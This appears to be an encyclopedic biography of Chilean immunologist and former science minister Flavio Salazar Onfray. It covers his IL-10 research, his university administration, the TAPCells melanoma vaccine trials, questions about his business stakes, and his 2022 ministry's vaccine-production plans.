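# Flavio Salazar: Chilean immunologist, university vice-rector and science minister

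## Training, university career and public offices

Flavio Salazar Onfray (born in Buenos Aires in 1965) is a Chilean immunologist, a former vice-rector of the University of Chile and a former minister of science. A member of the Communist Party, he served in President Gabriel Boric's first cabinet from 11 March to 6 September 2022. He did most of his work outside the ministry. He worked in a laboratory that took a melanoma vaccine into clinical trials, ran research policy for eight years at the University of Chile, the country's main public university, and wrote essays on scientists' obligations to the country that funds their work. He has argued for a decade that the state should direct more Chilean research toward national needs, and he has held posts in which he could try to put this into practice.

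### Training and research posts

Salazar trained in Sweden, studying biology at Uppsala University from 1988 to 1992 and completing a doctorate in immunology at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm in 1998. His early work concerned interleukin-10 (IL-10), a protein that immune cells use to signal to one another. Immune cells recognise a tumour by its antigens, molecules that mark cancer cells as targets. According to The Water Network's *Flavio Salazar, Vice Rector at Universidad de Chile*, a profile on a professional networking site, Salazar described how IL-10 inhibits these antigens and so helps a tumour to evade attack. He published this work in the *Journal of Experimental Medicine* in 1994 and the *Journal of Immunology* in 1997 and 1998. The melanoma vaccine that his Chilean group later developed addresses the same problem by presenting tumour antigens to the immune system.

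He returned to Chile in 1999 to a post in the immunology programme of the Institute of Biomedical Sciences, at the University of Chile's Faculty of Medicine. He started as an assistant professor and later became a full professor. He also founded two companies, Oncobiomed in 2002 and Bionex in 2007. He was president of the Chilean Society of Immunology and of the Latin American association of immunology societies (ALAI).

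His longest-held research office was deputy director of the Millennium Institute on Immunology and Immunotherapy, a Chilean centre of excellence. Biographical notes disagree about when he took it up. The author's note in Salazar Onfray (2024), *La ciencia como un derecho social para un desarrollo sostenible*, gives the dates 2005 to 2022, as does Dove Press' *Dr Flavio Salazar-Onfray*, a scientific publisher's profile of him as an editor. The note in Salazar Onfray (2016), *¿Qué universidad necesita Chile?*, gives 2009 as the start. The two sources for 2005 are so similar in wording that they probably go back to a single curriculum vitae, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The 2016 note is the oldest of the three and dates from when he still held the post. It is safest to say that he was deputy director by 2009, possibly from 2005, and stayed until 2022.

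### Vice-rector for research and development, 2014–2022

Salazar was the University of Chile's vice-rector for research and development from 2014 until March 2022. He was responsible for research policy, innovation and technology transfer, which means getting inventions out of the laboratory through patents, licences and new firms. His time in the post almost exactly matched Ennio Vivaldi's term as rector, from 2014 to 2022 (Consejo de Rectores, *Professor Rosa Devés assumes the Rectorship of the University of Chile*). Vivaldi wanted university research to matter more to the country, and Salazar's office did much of the work of securing agreements and money for this.

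Salazar's 2016 essay gives the fullest figures. Between 2014 and 2016, the university's researchers filed 93 patent applications in Chile and abroad, at a cost of close to 200 million pesos a year (roughly 290,000 dollars at the rate he used), and the university approved licences for 28 technologies. Salazar credited new innovation rules for both numbers. The inventions he singled out included a low-cost portable ultrasound scanner, methods for detecting red tide, lithium batteries, a detector of mineral deposits and the melanoma vaccine from his own laboratory.

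In 2016 the university secured about 22,000 million pesos (32 million dollars) for innovation and technology platforms from Corfo, the state agency for economic development. Salazar named four projects connected with this funding: a food centre called CETA, a hub for innovation and technology transfer, a national centre for health information systems, and a centre for productivity and sustainability in construction. Fondef, the public fund for applied research, supported another 22 projects worth 3,200 million pesos in total. Salazar also chaired the board of KnowHub Chile, a technology cluster.

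The university also signed agreements with state bodies that wanted access to its experts. The Ministry of the Interior sought help with disasters, the Ministry of Energy with the country's energy supply, and Senama, the national service for older people, with ageing. The army, the regional governments and the Ministry of Public Works had agreements too. Salazar wrote that these agreements let hundreds of academics contribute directly to the design of public policy. He conceded that the effort was still at an early stage, and he did not cite a policy that had changed as a result.

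It is hard to judge how much of this was Salazar's doing. The figures cover only the first three of his eight years as vice-rector, they come from Salazar himself, and there is no count of patents or licences before 2014 to compare them with. The number of research projects under way rose from 789 in 2011 to 1,163 in 2015, but the rise began before he took office, and researchers compete for most such grants in their own names. Salazar acknowledged that the university's position relative to other Chilean universities had slipped, which he attributed mainly to competitive funds no longer growing while private institutions had entered the system.

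The other clearly dated work is a university-wide policy on research, artistic creation and innovation. According to a resolution of the Universidad de Chile, the University Senate, which sets general policy, agreed on 30 June 2020 to draw it up together with the faculties and institutes. The Senate approved the text on 10 March 2022, one day before Salazar became minister. Salazar's vice-rectorate was a formal partner. The policy's supporting papers, which the university also published, include a memorandum of agreement between the Senate and the vice-rectorate, and criteria for choosing the members of the groups that coordinated the work. The vice-rectorate shares credit for the policy with the Senate, which made the decision to adopt it.

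### The 2016 essay on the university

Salazar explained the thinking behind this work in *¿Qué universidad necesita Chile?* ("What university does Chile need?"), published in the university's journal *Anales*. Chile was then debating a reform of higher education and, separately, new institutions for science. Salazar thought it was a mistake to separate the two debates, since universities carry out more than 90 per cent of the country's research.

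He began by describing two camps. One wanted a "world-class university" with an elite of professors and students, and would measure excellence by the indicators used in international rankings. It held that a university in the Amazon jungle should meet the same standards as one in Silicon Valley, that research should be funded according to productivity, whatever the subject, and that places should go to the applicants with the best grades and test scores. Salazar objected that, because Chile's school system is so segregated by income, this way of choosing students had filled the university with the children of better-off families. He added that the little guidance the Chilean state had given in recent decades mostly favored this camp.

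The other camp wanted a national university devoted to Chilean problems. Its members distrusted citation counts, which in their view had enriched foreign publishers and reduced discovery to a score. They wanted to fund research relevant to the nation or a region, and to consider class, gender and ethnicity as well as marks when admitting students. Salazar sympathised more with this camp but criticised it almost as harshly. He saw no evidence that the purely local problems it described existed, and he accused some of its members of contempt for what international publication can do for a society. He thought both camps ended up valuing science for its short-term economic use.

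Salazar argues that most regional problems are local effects of global ones. The whole planet is warming, but the damage differs from place to place, and researchers have to study it where it happens. Populations are ageing almost everywhere, but ageing in an unequal country without much industry differs from ageing in Europe. If that is right, a researcher in Santiago does not have to choose between a Chilean question and an international one. He thinks Chile's university should stop trying to be "a university of the north" in the south. He also thinks it should avoid cutting itself off, because foreign partners choose institutions by their reputation, which still depends on the usual indicators.

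He proposed keeping those indicators and adding others. He said assessments of scientists should also count the training of younger researchers, contributions to public policy, public communication, new technologies, interdisciplinary work and participation in political and philosophical debate, provided that assessors could find objective ways to measure them.

Supporters of the world-class university would object that any national mission lowers standards, but Salazar had largely met that point by keeping the international measures. In his essay, he raises a harder objection to the national camp, whose members want to fund relevant research but have not explained who decides what is relevant, or how. The same objection applies to his own proposal. Once relevance is a criterion, some body has to rank research on floods against research on dementia, and its members gain power over other people's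 research. Salazar called for objective mechanisms of participation to define relevance and priorities, but left their design to later discussion. Eight years later, he had a partial answer to the question of who should decide: the ministry, the funding agencies and the advisory bodies should all include more scientists and a wider range of them, including researchers still in training. He still had no procedure for settling disagreements among them, and scientists have their own interests when they decide which science the country needs.

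### How Chile governs its science

When Salazar wrote the 2016 essay, Chile's main public research body was CONICYT, a commission under the Ministry of Education, created by a 1968 law to plan, coordinate and promote science. A presidential commission had backed a separate ministry. Salazar welcomed this but saw three threats that a ministry alone would not remove: funding was too low and too scattered, the higher-education reform barely mentioned science, and administrators were imposing too many rules on grant programmes. To address the last problem, he wanted more scientists on CONICYT's councils, more staff to manage the programmes, and strict audits after spending instead of elaborate controls beforehand.

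Two years later, Law 21.105 of 2018 established the Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation and, under it, the National Research and Development Agency (ANID), which replaced CONICYT. The ministry advises the president and prepares policy, while ANID awards most public research grants and scholarships through competitions. A national council proposes long-term strategy, and a committee of ministers coordinates the parts of government whose work involves research. Regional secretaries represent the ministry in five large zones. Corfo, which had funded much of the University of Chile's innovation work, remains a separate agency, so the science minister does not control all public money for innovation.

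President Sebastián Piñera chose the neurobiologist Andrés Couve as the first science minister in December 2018, and the ministry began operating on 1 October 2019 with 45 officials. Couve stayed until the change of government in March 2022, when Salazar became the second person to hold the office. The ministry was then less than two and a half years old.

The new structure did not resolve the first of his three complaints. Salazar Onfray, who had by then served briefly as science minister, wrote in 2024 that for more than a decade Chile had never spent more than 0.38 per cent of its GDP on science and technology, against an average of 2.5 per cent in the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries to which Chile belongs. He blamed a historic lack of political action for budgets that fell short of the commitments made in law.

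### Posts since leaving government

After leaving the cabinet, Salazar continued his academic work at the Institute of Biomedical Sciences. The Chilean Academy of Sciences admitted him as a corresponding member in 2023. Since 2024 he has also sat on an advisory group of the Pan American Health Organization, the World Health Organization's regional office. The group deals with how Latin America and the Caribbean could develop and produce more of their own medicines and health technologies.

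Salazar's most recent office is in the University Senate, which approved the research policy in 2022. Buitrago (2026), in *¿Ciencia para Chile o para las grandes tecnológicas?*, a report for the news site El Ciudadano, described him on 24 November 2026 as its current vice-president. Under the electoral decree of July 2026, Universidad de Chile's *Convoca a elección de representantes del estamento académico, de estudiantes* (2026), the rector presides over 36 elected members: 27 academics, seven students and two representatives of the non-academic staff. The decree called elections for 19 August 2026 and ended the terms of the sitting academic members on 1 September, so Salazar presumably won or renewed his seat in that vote.

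The Senate's vice-president can run its meetings. Universidad de Chile's *Acta 811 de 28 de agosto de 2025* (2025) records the then vice-president, Sergio Celis, directing a session whose agenda included the election of the Senate's board for a term from September to September. If Salazar's term follows the same calendar, it will last until September 2027. He was already vice-president when he criticised the government's agreement with OpenAI in November 2026.

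## The melanoma vaccine and the companies formed to develop it

Salazar's research in Sweden on the signalling protein IL-10 concerned how killer T cells find a tumour. These white blood cells respond to short protein fragments on a cancer cell's surface. Inside the cell, a transporter called TAP carries the fragments to MHC class I molecules, which display them on the surface. If the cell has too few fragments, too little TAP or too little MHC class I, T cells have trouble detecting the tumour.

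IL-10 causes such a shortage. Matsuda, Salazar and colleagues (1994), in *Interleukin 10 pretreatment protects target cells*, found that tumour cells treated with IL-10 carried less MHC class I and that killer T cells destroyed fewer of them. The T cells attached to the treated cells as well as before, so the team suspected a fault in the display of fragments. Salazar-Onfray, Petersson and colleagues, in *IL-10 converts mouse lymphoma cells to a CTL-resistant, nk-sensitive phenotype*, found that IL-10 lowered MHC class I on mouse lymphoma cells, but adding fragments from outside raised it again. The cells could evidently still make the display molecules but lacked fragments to put in them. Salazar-Onfray, Charo and colleagues (1997) reported a likely reason in *Down regulation of the expression and function of the transporter*. Mouse tumour cells that produced IL-10 had less of the transporter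 TAP, and it worked less well.

These experiments were done on cells in the laboratory, so they don't show how much tumours in patients depend on this mechanism. The vaccine that Salazar's group later made in Chile uses other cells to show tumour fragments to T cells, in the hope that better-trained T cells will find whatever the tumour still displays. It does not repair the tumour's own display.

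### How the vaccine works

The vaccine is called TAPCells, short for "tumour antigen presenting cells", and each patient's dose is made from their own blood. *Long-Term Survival and Immune Response Dynamics in Melanoma Patients* (Tittarelli, Pereda and colleagues, 2024), on which Salazar is the last-named author, describes the procedure. The blood bank at the University of Chile's hospital collected white blood cells from the patient, and laboratory staff left them in dishes for two hours. Monocytes, a type of white blood cell, stuck to the plastic, and the staff removed the rest. They grew the monocytes for a day with two signalling proteins that turn them into something close to dendritic cells, which start an immune attack by showing fragments of the target to T cells. They then added TRIMEL, an extract of melanoma cells, let the cultured cells mature for two more days, and froze them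 until they were needed.

Patients received four injections into the skin, on days 0, 10, 30 and 50, each with 10 to 20 million cells. The injections also contained an adjuvant, a substance that strengthens the immune response. Most patients received keyhole limpet haemocyanin (KLH), a protein from a mollusc's blood, and some received aluminium hydroxide instead. KLH is so foreign to the human body that it activates helper T cells, whose signals can support the response to the tumour fragments injected with it. The choice of adjuvant made no detectable difference to survival, but the comparison is weak because only 18 of the 86 trial patients did not receive KLH.

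TRIMEL is made from three melanoma cell lines that researchers in Santiago grew from patients' lymph nodes. The laboratory heats the cells to 42°C for an hour, rests them at body temperature for two, bursts them by repeated freezing and thawing, and irradiates the result.

A simpler vaccine would contain one chosen target, but a tumour can escape it by no longer making that target. Telomerase, an enzyme that lets cancer cells keep dividing, is among the most widely shared targets, yet only about 85 per cent of cancers reactivate it, according to Hussain, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Telomerase as a therapeutic Bullseye*. The MHC molecules that define tissue type also differ from person to person, so a given fragment of a target suits only some patients. Rojas-Sepúlveda, Tittarelli and colleagues (2018), in *Tumor lysate-based vaccines*, argue that TRIMEL supplies nearly all the potential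 melanoma targets at once, works for any tissue type and does not require doctors to obtain enough of the patient's own tumour. However, it is hard to tell which of its ingredients matter.

The melanoma cells are heated because dendritic cells respond weakly to a target unless they also detect signs of damage. Heat makes melanoma cells release a protein called HMGB1 and move another, calreticulin, to their surface, and both serve as danger signals. González, Chernobrovkin and colleagues (2018), in *Proteomic Identification of Heat Shock-Induced Danger Signals in a Melanoma Cell Lysate*, report that dendritic cells loaded with TRIMEL made a melanoma-specific T cell clone release five times as much interferon-gamma, a sign of activation, as dendritic cells loaded with unheated extract did. They then compared about 2,800 proteins in heated and unheated cells. Heating raised the levels of 18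 and lowered the levels of 73, and another 32 appeared only in the heated samples. The amount of HMGB1 did not change, which suggests that heat releases the protein without making the cells produce more of it.

Some evidence for mixing several cell lines comes from gallbladder cancer, a major health problem in Chile. Rojas-Sepúlveda and colleagues found that heated extracts from individual gallbladder cancer lines did not significantly mature dendritic cells, but mixtures of three lines did. These matured dendritic cells then activated T cells. The team did all of this in the laboratory and presented it as groundwork for a possible treatment.

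### Results in patients

Salazar's group gave TAPCells to 86 melanoma patients in phase I/II trials, which test safety and look for early signs of benefit. Sixty-six had stage IV disease, with cancer that had spread to distant parts of the body. Eighteen had stage III, with spread nearer the original tumour, and two had early disease. Another 24 patients with advanced melanoma received the vaccine between 2009 and 2011 under compassionate use, which allows doctors to give an unapproved treatment to people who have no satisfactory alternative and cannot join a trial. The side effects were mild. Of the 86 trial patients, 25 had reactions such as redness at the injection site or a slight fever.

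A month after the last dose, the researchers tested each patient's skin with TRIMEL. A hard swelling at least 5 millimetres wide counted as a delayed-type hypersensitivity (DTH) reaction, a sign that the patient had formed immune memory against the extract. About 62 per cent of the trial patients reacted. Tittarelli and colleagues then followed survival for a median of more than 15 years. Their results for the 84 trial patients with stage III or IV disease are below, with three-year figures by stage calculated from their patient counts.

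| Group | Patients | Median survival | Alive after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stage III and IV | 84 | 16 months | 37% |
| DTH reaction | 49 | 36 months | 53% |
| No DTH reaction | 31 | 11 months | 16% |
| Stage III | 18 | 65 months | 61% |
| Stage IV | 66 | 14.5 months | 30% |

After five years, 39 per cent of the patients with a DTH reaction were alive, compared with 13 per cent of those without one. In the compassionate-use group, the 15 of 24 patients who reacted lived for a median of 34 months, compared with 9 months for the rest. The similar pattern in both groups suggests that the link between the skin reaction and survival is real.

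### Did the vaccine prolong survival?

Tittarelli and colleagues write that TAPCells "induces long-term survival" in some patients. Their data cannot establish that, because every patient in the study received the vaccine. The study compares patients who had a DTH reaction to the vaccine with those who did not, and these groups differed before the first injection. Patients with milder disease, who would have lived longer anyway, were more likely to react. The reaction occurred in 83 per cent of stage III patients, but in only 46 per cent of those whose melanoma had reached organs other than the lungs.

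Even after adjustment for stage, spread and other factors, patients with a DTH reaction died at about a third of the rate of the others. Stage alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, but a statistical adjustment covers only what researchers have recorded. Patients who reacted strongly may simply have had healthier immune systems, which would have held off the cancer for longer without any vaccine. Also, nearly three months passed between the first injection and the skin test, so a patient whose cancer advanced quickly in that time could have become too ill to react and then died soon afterwards.

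A better argument for the vaccine is that, according to González and colleagues, patients without a DTH reaction survived about as long as untreated patients. If the vaccine did nothing and the skin test only separated stronger patients from weaker ones, those without a reaction should have done worse than the untreated group, which would contain both kinds. If they did just as well, something must have helped the vaccinated group as a whole.

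The difference in survival could come from how the trials chose their patients. Participants needed a life expectancy of more than three months and had to be fairly fit, and people with cancer in the brain were excluded. These rules raise a group's average survival before anyone receives an injection. Unless the untreated patients met the same conditions, the comparison is weak evidence that the vaccine prolongs survival. Only a trial that randomly assigned patients to receive the vaccine or not would settle the question.

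Survival in vaccine trials can depend heavily on which patients are chosen. Tittarelli and colleagues discuss another dendritic-cell vaccine for melanoma, whose recipients lived for a median of 49.4 months, three times as long as the TAPCells patients. But two-thirds of those given the other vaccine had no detectable metastases when treated. Those with measurable metastases lived for a median of 18.5 months, close to the TAPCells result. Tittarelli and colleagues also cite Canvaxin, a vaccine made from whole melanoma cells, which did no better than a placebo in a randomised phase III trial of roughly 500 stage IV patients.

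Of the 84 trial patients, 31 lived for at least three years, and half of those lived for more than twelve. Newer drugs probably do not explain their survival. Checkpoint inhibitors, which release a brake on T cells and have transformed melanoma treatment, were not yet approved when the patients received the vaccine, and Chile's public health system began to cover two of these drugs for metastatic melanoma only in 2019. But some people with metastatic melanoma survived for years before checkpoint inhibitors existed, and because the trial had no control group, nobody can say how many of the 31 would have done so without the vaccine.

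Earlier work by the group had linked the DTH reaction to a rise in two types of helper T cell in the blood. When Tittarelli and colleagues sorted the same data by length of survival, they found no association with either type. Blood levels of interleukin-17A, an immune signal, rose only in long-term survivors, but that analysis included just four of them.

Dendritic-cell vaccines still have a limited role in cancer treatment. Sipuleucel-T, a cell-based treatment for advanced prostate cancer, improved survival and won approval in the United States, but melanoma vaccines have mostly had weak effects. Tittarelli and colleagues now think such vaccines would be most useful alongside checkpoint inhibitors, which often fail when few T cells have entered a tumour, because a vaccine might supply those cells. For TAPCells this remains a proposal, since the patients in the 2024 results received the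 vaccine between the early 2000s and 2011, and almost none had received a checkpoint inhibitor beforehand.

### The companies and CIPER's questions

Salazar and his scientific and clinical colleagues founded Oncobiomed to take TAPCells beyond small trials. This required clean production facilities and larger clinical studies, which cost more than a university laboratory can usually raise. Several other firms followed. The University of Chile owned the patents on his group's technologies, including TAPCells and TRIMEL, and companies could develop them under licence.

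The investigative outlet CIPER sent Salazar Onfray four sets of questions about these businesses shortly before he became minister in March 2022. The stakes and activities described below come from his written reply.

| Company | Purpose | Salazar's stake and the company's position in early 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Oncobiomed (2002) | Development of TAPCells | Left as a partner in 2015; about 6% indirectly |
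| Bionex (2007) | Advice to academics on grant applications and business models | Former partner; closed in 2021 |
| Oncocellus | Clinical services for cancer patients, run with the company Cellus | None; Oncobiomed sold its shares to Cellus in 2020 |
| Oncobiotech (2018) | A technology venture that never got under way | 9.9%; inactive and about to dissolve |
| Oncobiomed Translational Research (2020) | TAPCells treatment in Chile | About 6% indirectly; inactive |
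| Innovia | Investment and consulting | Joined in 2021; held his indirect stake in Oncobiomed |

CIPER was concerned that a minister might have business ties to people who sold services to the state. The owners of the Cellus clinic, whose services included PCR tests, had been Salazar's partners in Oncocellus and Oncobiotech. CIPER also found in government procurement records that Bionex had sold advice between 2009 and 2014 to the University of Chile, where Salazar was an academic, and that Oncobiomed had worked for other public bodies between 2008 and 2010. CIPER asked whether his companies would keep seeking public contracts, and pointed out that selling his shares would not fully resolve the issue because his former partners would remain in the companies.

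Salazar replied that there was no conflict of interest. He said his connection with the companies was largely historical and that he had no management role in any of them. He would keep his indirect minority stake in Oncobiomed as a passive partner, within the limits that applied to public officials. He wrote that Cellus had begun selling PCR tests only after its business with Oncobiomed ended, and that he had no interest in its current work. He also defended such companies in principle. The state encourages scientists to found them, and in his view a new technology needs its inventors' know-how to move beyond the laboratory.

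His main safeguard was the university's 2015 innovation rules, which let academics own up to 9.9 per cent of a technology company provided that they do not help to run it. He said that all his holdings complied. The rules strike a reasonable balance for a professor, who keeps an interest in an invention without controlling the firm that sells it. They are less adequate for a minister. Salazar himself noted that the research agency ANID gives such companies financial incentives, and ANID belongs to the ministry he was about to lead. A passive shareholder with 6 per cent still gains if the company wins public support. He said that Oncobiotech and Innovia had received no subsidies, but gave no similar assurance about Oncobiomed.

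Salazar wrote that the companies in which he held shares had not sought contracts with the state and would not do so. This seems to conflict with the Oncobiomed contracts of 2008 to 2010, which he did not mention, unless he meant only more recent years. His claim that he shared no ownership with Cellus also needs qualifying, since by his own account both he and Cellus held shares in Oncobiotech. Neither point is evidence of wrongdoing. The contracts CIPER listed date from before he became a minister, and he said Oncobiotech had never done any business.

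Chilean ministers must also publish a declaration of their assets and interests. According to La Tercera's *Gabinete de Gabriel Boric*, 23 of the 24 cabinet members had done so by 23 April 2022.

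## Minister of science, March to September 2022

On a Sunday in January 2022, Salazar received a WhatsApp message from Camila Vallejo, a member of Gabriel Boric's campaign team, about possibly becoming science minister. Boric, then president-elect, phoned a few days later to offer him the post and announced the appointment that Friday, 21 January. Salazar gave this account to Sandoval Casado for *Sinovac y Laguna Carén* (2023), a journalism thesis about Chile's attempts to make vaccines again, and said he did not know who had recommended him. He took office on 11 March, shortly after CIPER had questioned him about his companies.

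Salazar's Communist Party and Boric's Frente Amplio both belonged to Apruebo Dignidad, the left-wing coalition that had backed Boric for president. The older centre-left parties, known as Socialismo Democrático, joined the government only after he won. The division of ministries between the two groups became important in September 2022, when Salazar lost his post.

### The case for directing science

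In its public account for 2022, the Ministerio de Ciencia under Salazar argued that the state had done little more than hand out money while universities and researchers competed for it. The ministry blamed this system for concentrating resources, favouring the capital, attracting little private investment and making it hard for young researchers to find a place. It also said that research had grown slowly and had little effect outside universities.

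The account does not explain how competition causes all this, but there are probably two reasons. Grant panels tend to favour applicants with long publication records, which are easiest to build at large, well-equipped universities, so each round of grants strengthens the winners of the last one. Some projects are also too big for any single applicant. A vaccine factory, for example, needs several ministries, a university and private companies to act together, and individual grants give none of them a reason to start.

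Salazar wanted the state to choose some national goals and bring these groups together to reach them. His ministry had four aims: more money for research in every field, more research outside Santiago, sovereignty in strategic technologies, and wider public access to knowledge. Technological sovereignty meant that Chile should be able to develop and control the technology it depends on. He linked this to the economy's heavy reliance on raw material exports. In an editorial written as minister, Salazar (2022) wrote that science and technology were not luxuries for rich countries, and he repeated the sentence in his 2024 essay on science as a social right. The essay gave lithium as an example. He argued that Chile should use foreign interest in the metal to acquire technology, train technicians and build up local suppliers, without relaxing its environmental rules.

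In the 2024 essay, Salazar Onfray also argues on moral grounds that knowledge accumulates through the work of a whole society but that industry has turned it into a commodity with privileged access. He thinks all citizens should have the right to receive a scientific education, take part in research and benefit from its results. He notes that Chile's 1980 constitution protects education and culture but does not explicitly recognise a right to science.

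This right supports the parts of his programme that call for publishing research openly and teaching science well in every region. It does not settle who should choose what scientists study, because a country could give everyone access to the results and still let researchers pick their own subjects. The essay's foreign examples do not settle this either. Salazar cites South Korea and Germany as countries that tied research to national goals and prospered, but both also spend a far larger share of their income on research than Chile does, and their success could come from that money rather than from the national goals. Low spending could also explain much of what his ministry blamed on competition, including the lack of openings for young researchers.

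The case for letting researchers choose what they study is that nobody can reliably predict which work will be useful. For example, Alexis Kalergis, an immunologist at Chile's Catholic University, had spent many years on a vaccine against a respiratory virus that affects infants. That work brought him into contact with the Chinese company Sinovac in 2019. The connection helped Chile get Sinovac's Covid-19 vaccine early, although nobody had funded his research to prepare for a coronavirus.

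Open competition also gives scientists some protection from politics. Salazar warns in his essay that short-term political and economic interests could dominate science policy and weaken the influence of specialists. He objects only to relying entirely on competition, and he would keep peer review and excellence in basic science. But neither the essay nor the public account specifies how much of the budget the state should direct.

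In 2020 the biochemist Alejandro Rojas and his team at the Universidad Austral patented a possible Covid-19 treatment based on alpaca antibodies. They applied to more than a hundred funding programmes in different countries but didn't get the money to develop it, partly because international funders considered Chile too rich. Rojas told Sandoval Casado that Andrés Couve, the science minister before Salazar, never believed in the project. Salazar did, and invited Rojas to join the board of a planned vaccine centre. Rojas lost contact with the ministry as soon as Salazar left office. A minister with money to direct could have helped Rojas where grant panels had not, but his prospects would then have depended on who the minister was.

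Before Salazar arrived, Chile had already started on a middle course, in which the state chooses the subject and researchers compete to work on it. According to the ministry, the research agency ANID had set aside 14 billion pesos for strategic subjects in 2022, including funding for 83 new projects, and this part of its budget had grown by half since 2019. Salazar differed more from his predecessors in his plan for the state to help build factories and satellites.

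### Announcements and results

Salazar was minister only briefly and worked under a 2022 budget drawn up by the previous government. He left office 24 days before Boric's government sent its first budget to Congress. Most of his measures are therefore known only as plans in the public account, which gives no costs or completion dates for them.

The most immediate measure was a general six-month extension of scholarship funding. It is unclear from the account how many students would receive it or whether payments had begun. Salazar also wanted to change Becas Chile, the state's scholarships for postgraduate study abroad, and combine them with programmes in Chile. Semanario Local reported that he told Radio Usach the competition would reopen within days, but that in future the state would decide the priority fields for some of the places.

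The ministry promised the regions a new research fund, a network of research and innovation centres, and a science coordinator for each region without a regional secretary. The regional secretariats predated Salazar's term, since the account lists their establishment among the achievements of 2021, along with the National AI Policy. The research centres were new, but the account does not give their locations.

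The technology transfer bill that Salazar sponsored dealt with intellectual property, public archives of research and support for science-based companies, all problems he knew from his years as vice-rector. It had still not become law in 2024, two years after he left office, when he described it as being at an advanced stage of debate in Congress.

Chile's national space programme was also under way before he took office. Salazar's ministry planned to add a network of regional aerospace centres to design and build satellites that would collect data on climate change, drought and natural disasters. When he lost his post, he was seeking money for a space centre in the 2023 budget.

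That budget was to be the main test of his programme. Salazar told Sandoval Casado that he was preparing to request a 28 per cent increase for the ministry. Part would go to ANID, and part directly to regional governments, public research centres and universities. The finance ministry could have cut the request even if he had stayed. In 2024 he was still complaining that Chile spent too little on research.

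### The vaccine plan

Vaccine production was the clearest test of technological sovereignty, since Chile had made its own vaccines for more than a century before the state plant closed in 2002. The plant had gone years without investment, and the health ministry estimated that modernising it would cost at least 50 million dollars. Osvaldo Artaza, who became health minister in 2002, told Sandoval Casado that the government had to choose between the plant and AUGE, a programme of guaranteed health care. Mario Marcel, the budget director who made this argument, was finance minister in 2022 when Salazar sought money for a new plant.

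Importing vaccines worked well enough until Covid-19, when countries with factories gave priority to their own people. Chile still obtained vaccines quickly, through early deals and by hosting clinical trials, but it could buy only what manufacturers would sell. Salazar concluded that world production could not respond fast enough for every country, Mediabanco reported from a meeting of ministers in 2022.

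He had held this view before the pandemic. In 2017 he and Kalergis proposed a study of how Chile might make vaccines again, but neither the University of Chile nor the development agency Corfo took it up. Carlos Saffie, later the university's director of innovation, thought the proposal was too academic and lacked partners and an engineering design. Saffie revived the idea during the pandemic with the support of Salazar, then vice-rector, and the rector, Ennio Vivaldi. According to the Universidad de Chile's *Acta 636 plenaria 08 de julio de 2021* (2021), Salazar's and Vivaldi's offices presented it to the University Senate in July 2021.

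#### The university's vaccine centre

The university wanted to build the centre at Parque Carén, on land it owns west of Santiago. The centre would make antibodies, other biological drugs and adenoviral vaccines, which use a modified virus to carry instructions for a harmless piece of the target germ into the body's cells. ReiThera, an Italian company one-third owned by the Italian state, was to supply the vaccine technology and be the first customer. MercoPress' *Italian pharmaceuticals to be produced in Chile with Bill Gates grant* (2021) reported that ReiThera had a 1.4 million dollar grant from the Gates Foundation. The grant was for developing vaccines and was tiny compared with the cost of a factory.

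Salazar's team put the total at almost 74 million dollars. The state would contribute about 30 million through Corfo and the Ministry of Public Works, and in return public bodies would hold 40 per cent of the seats on the board. The university hoped to raise the rest from companies, neighbouring countries and the European Union, which had promised to support its applications for loans.

Published descriptions of the plant differ. A university statement carried by Mediabanco gives an area of more than 7,000 square metres and a capacity of 100 million doses a year. Salazar told a committee of deputies in June 2022 that the plant would have two floors totalling 14,000 square metres and handle orders of up to 40 million doses. These figures may be consistent, since the smaller area may refer to one floor and a plant could fill several orders in a year. The upper floor would make batches of about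 5,000 doses for clinical trials, which Chilean scientists such as Rojas could not produce in Chile.

The business case had weaknesses. Vaccine plants have high fixed costs and need to stay busy, and Salazar told the deputies that no single country had enough demand to support one. The centre would therefore have to sell across Latin America. Its first customer's Covid-19 vaccine had only completed early trials, and most Chileans had already received other vaccines. Sergio Vásquez, a vet who works in sales for the German company Merck, objected to state production more generally, arguing that a private producer that overspends goes bankrupt, while the state covers a public producer's losses. The mixed board might have reduced that risk if the private partners put in their share.

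In March 2022, Salazar and the ministers of health, economy, public works and foreign affairs met the university's team at La Moneda, the presidential palace. The ministers expressed support and agreed to set up a commission, led by the Ministry of Science, to work out the state's part, but they did not commit any money. Salazar later recalled that the president's advisers were less enthusiastic than the ministers. He visited Argentina and Cuba to study their industries, and meant to approach Mexico and Brazil, which could have put the vaccine into vials, but he lost his post before he could go.

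The government's 2023 budget contained nothing for the centre. Salazar had expected 15 million dollars through Corfo for equipment, and money from Public Works for the building. In January 2023 the university had a basic design, a business plan and permits, but was still waiting for the state to join. Little seems to have changed by 2024, when Salazar described Parque Carén in an essay as a project in need of "a new push".

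Salazar's removal probably hurt the plan. The health minister, María Begoña Yarza, left the cabinet on the same day, and Vivaldi's term as rector had also ended, so three of the plan's strongest supporters lost their positions within months. But Salazar might not have got the money even if he had stayed, because the advisers had doubts before the reshuffle and the finance ministry had already refused a similar investment.

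#### The Sinovac plant

Sinovac's project advanced faster because it did not depend on public money. On 12 May 2022, Sinovac (2022) announced the start of work on a $100 million plant in Quilicura, on the northern edge of Santiago, and expected to finish it in the first half of 2023. The company would make the vaccine in China and ship it in bulk to the Chilean plant, which would put it into vials and distribute it across the region.

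| | Parque Carén centre | Sinovac plant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Making vaccines and other biological drugs | Filling and packing vaccines made in China |
| Planned cost | About $74 million | $100 million |
| State contribution | About $30 million sought | None |
| Planned capacity | 100 million doses a year | Up to 50 million doses a year |

At the ceremony for the start of construction, Salazar said that the plant would bring Chile back into vaccine production and help to develop a centre of research and technology, Semanario Local reported. After leaving office, however, he told Sandoval Casado that it could bring prestige, scientific contacts and faster access to doses, but not much more. Cecilia Ibarra, an engineer who has studied the history of Chilean vaccines, called filling and packing a very simple operation. Rojas thought it a useful capacity only if Chile could also develop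 the technology itself. By Salazar's own definition of sovereignty, Ibarra and Rojas were right, because in an emergency a packing plant would still depend on China for the vaccine.

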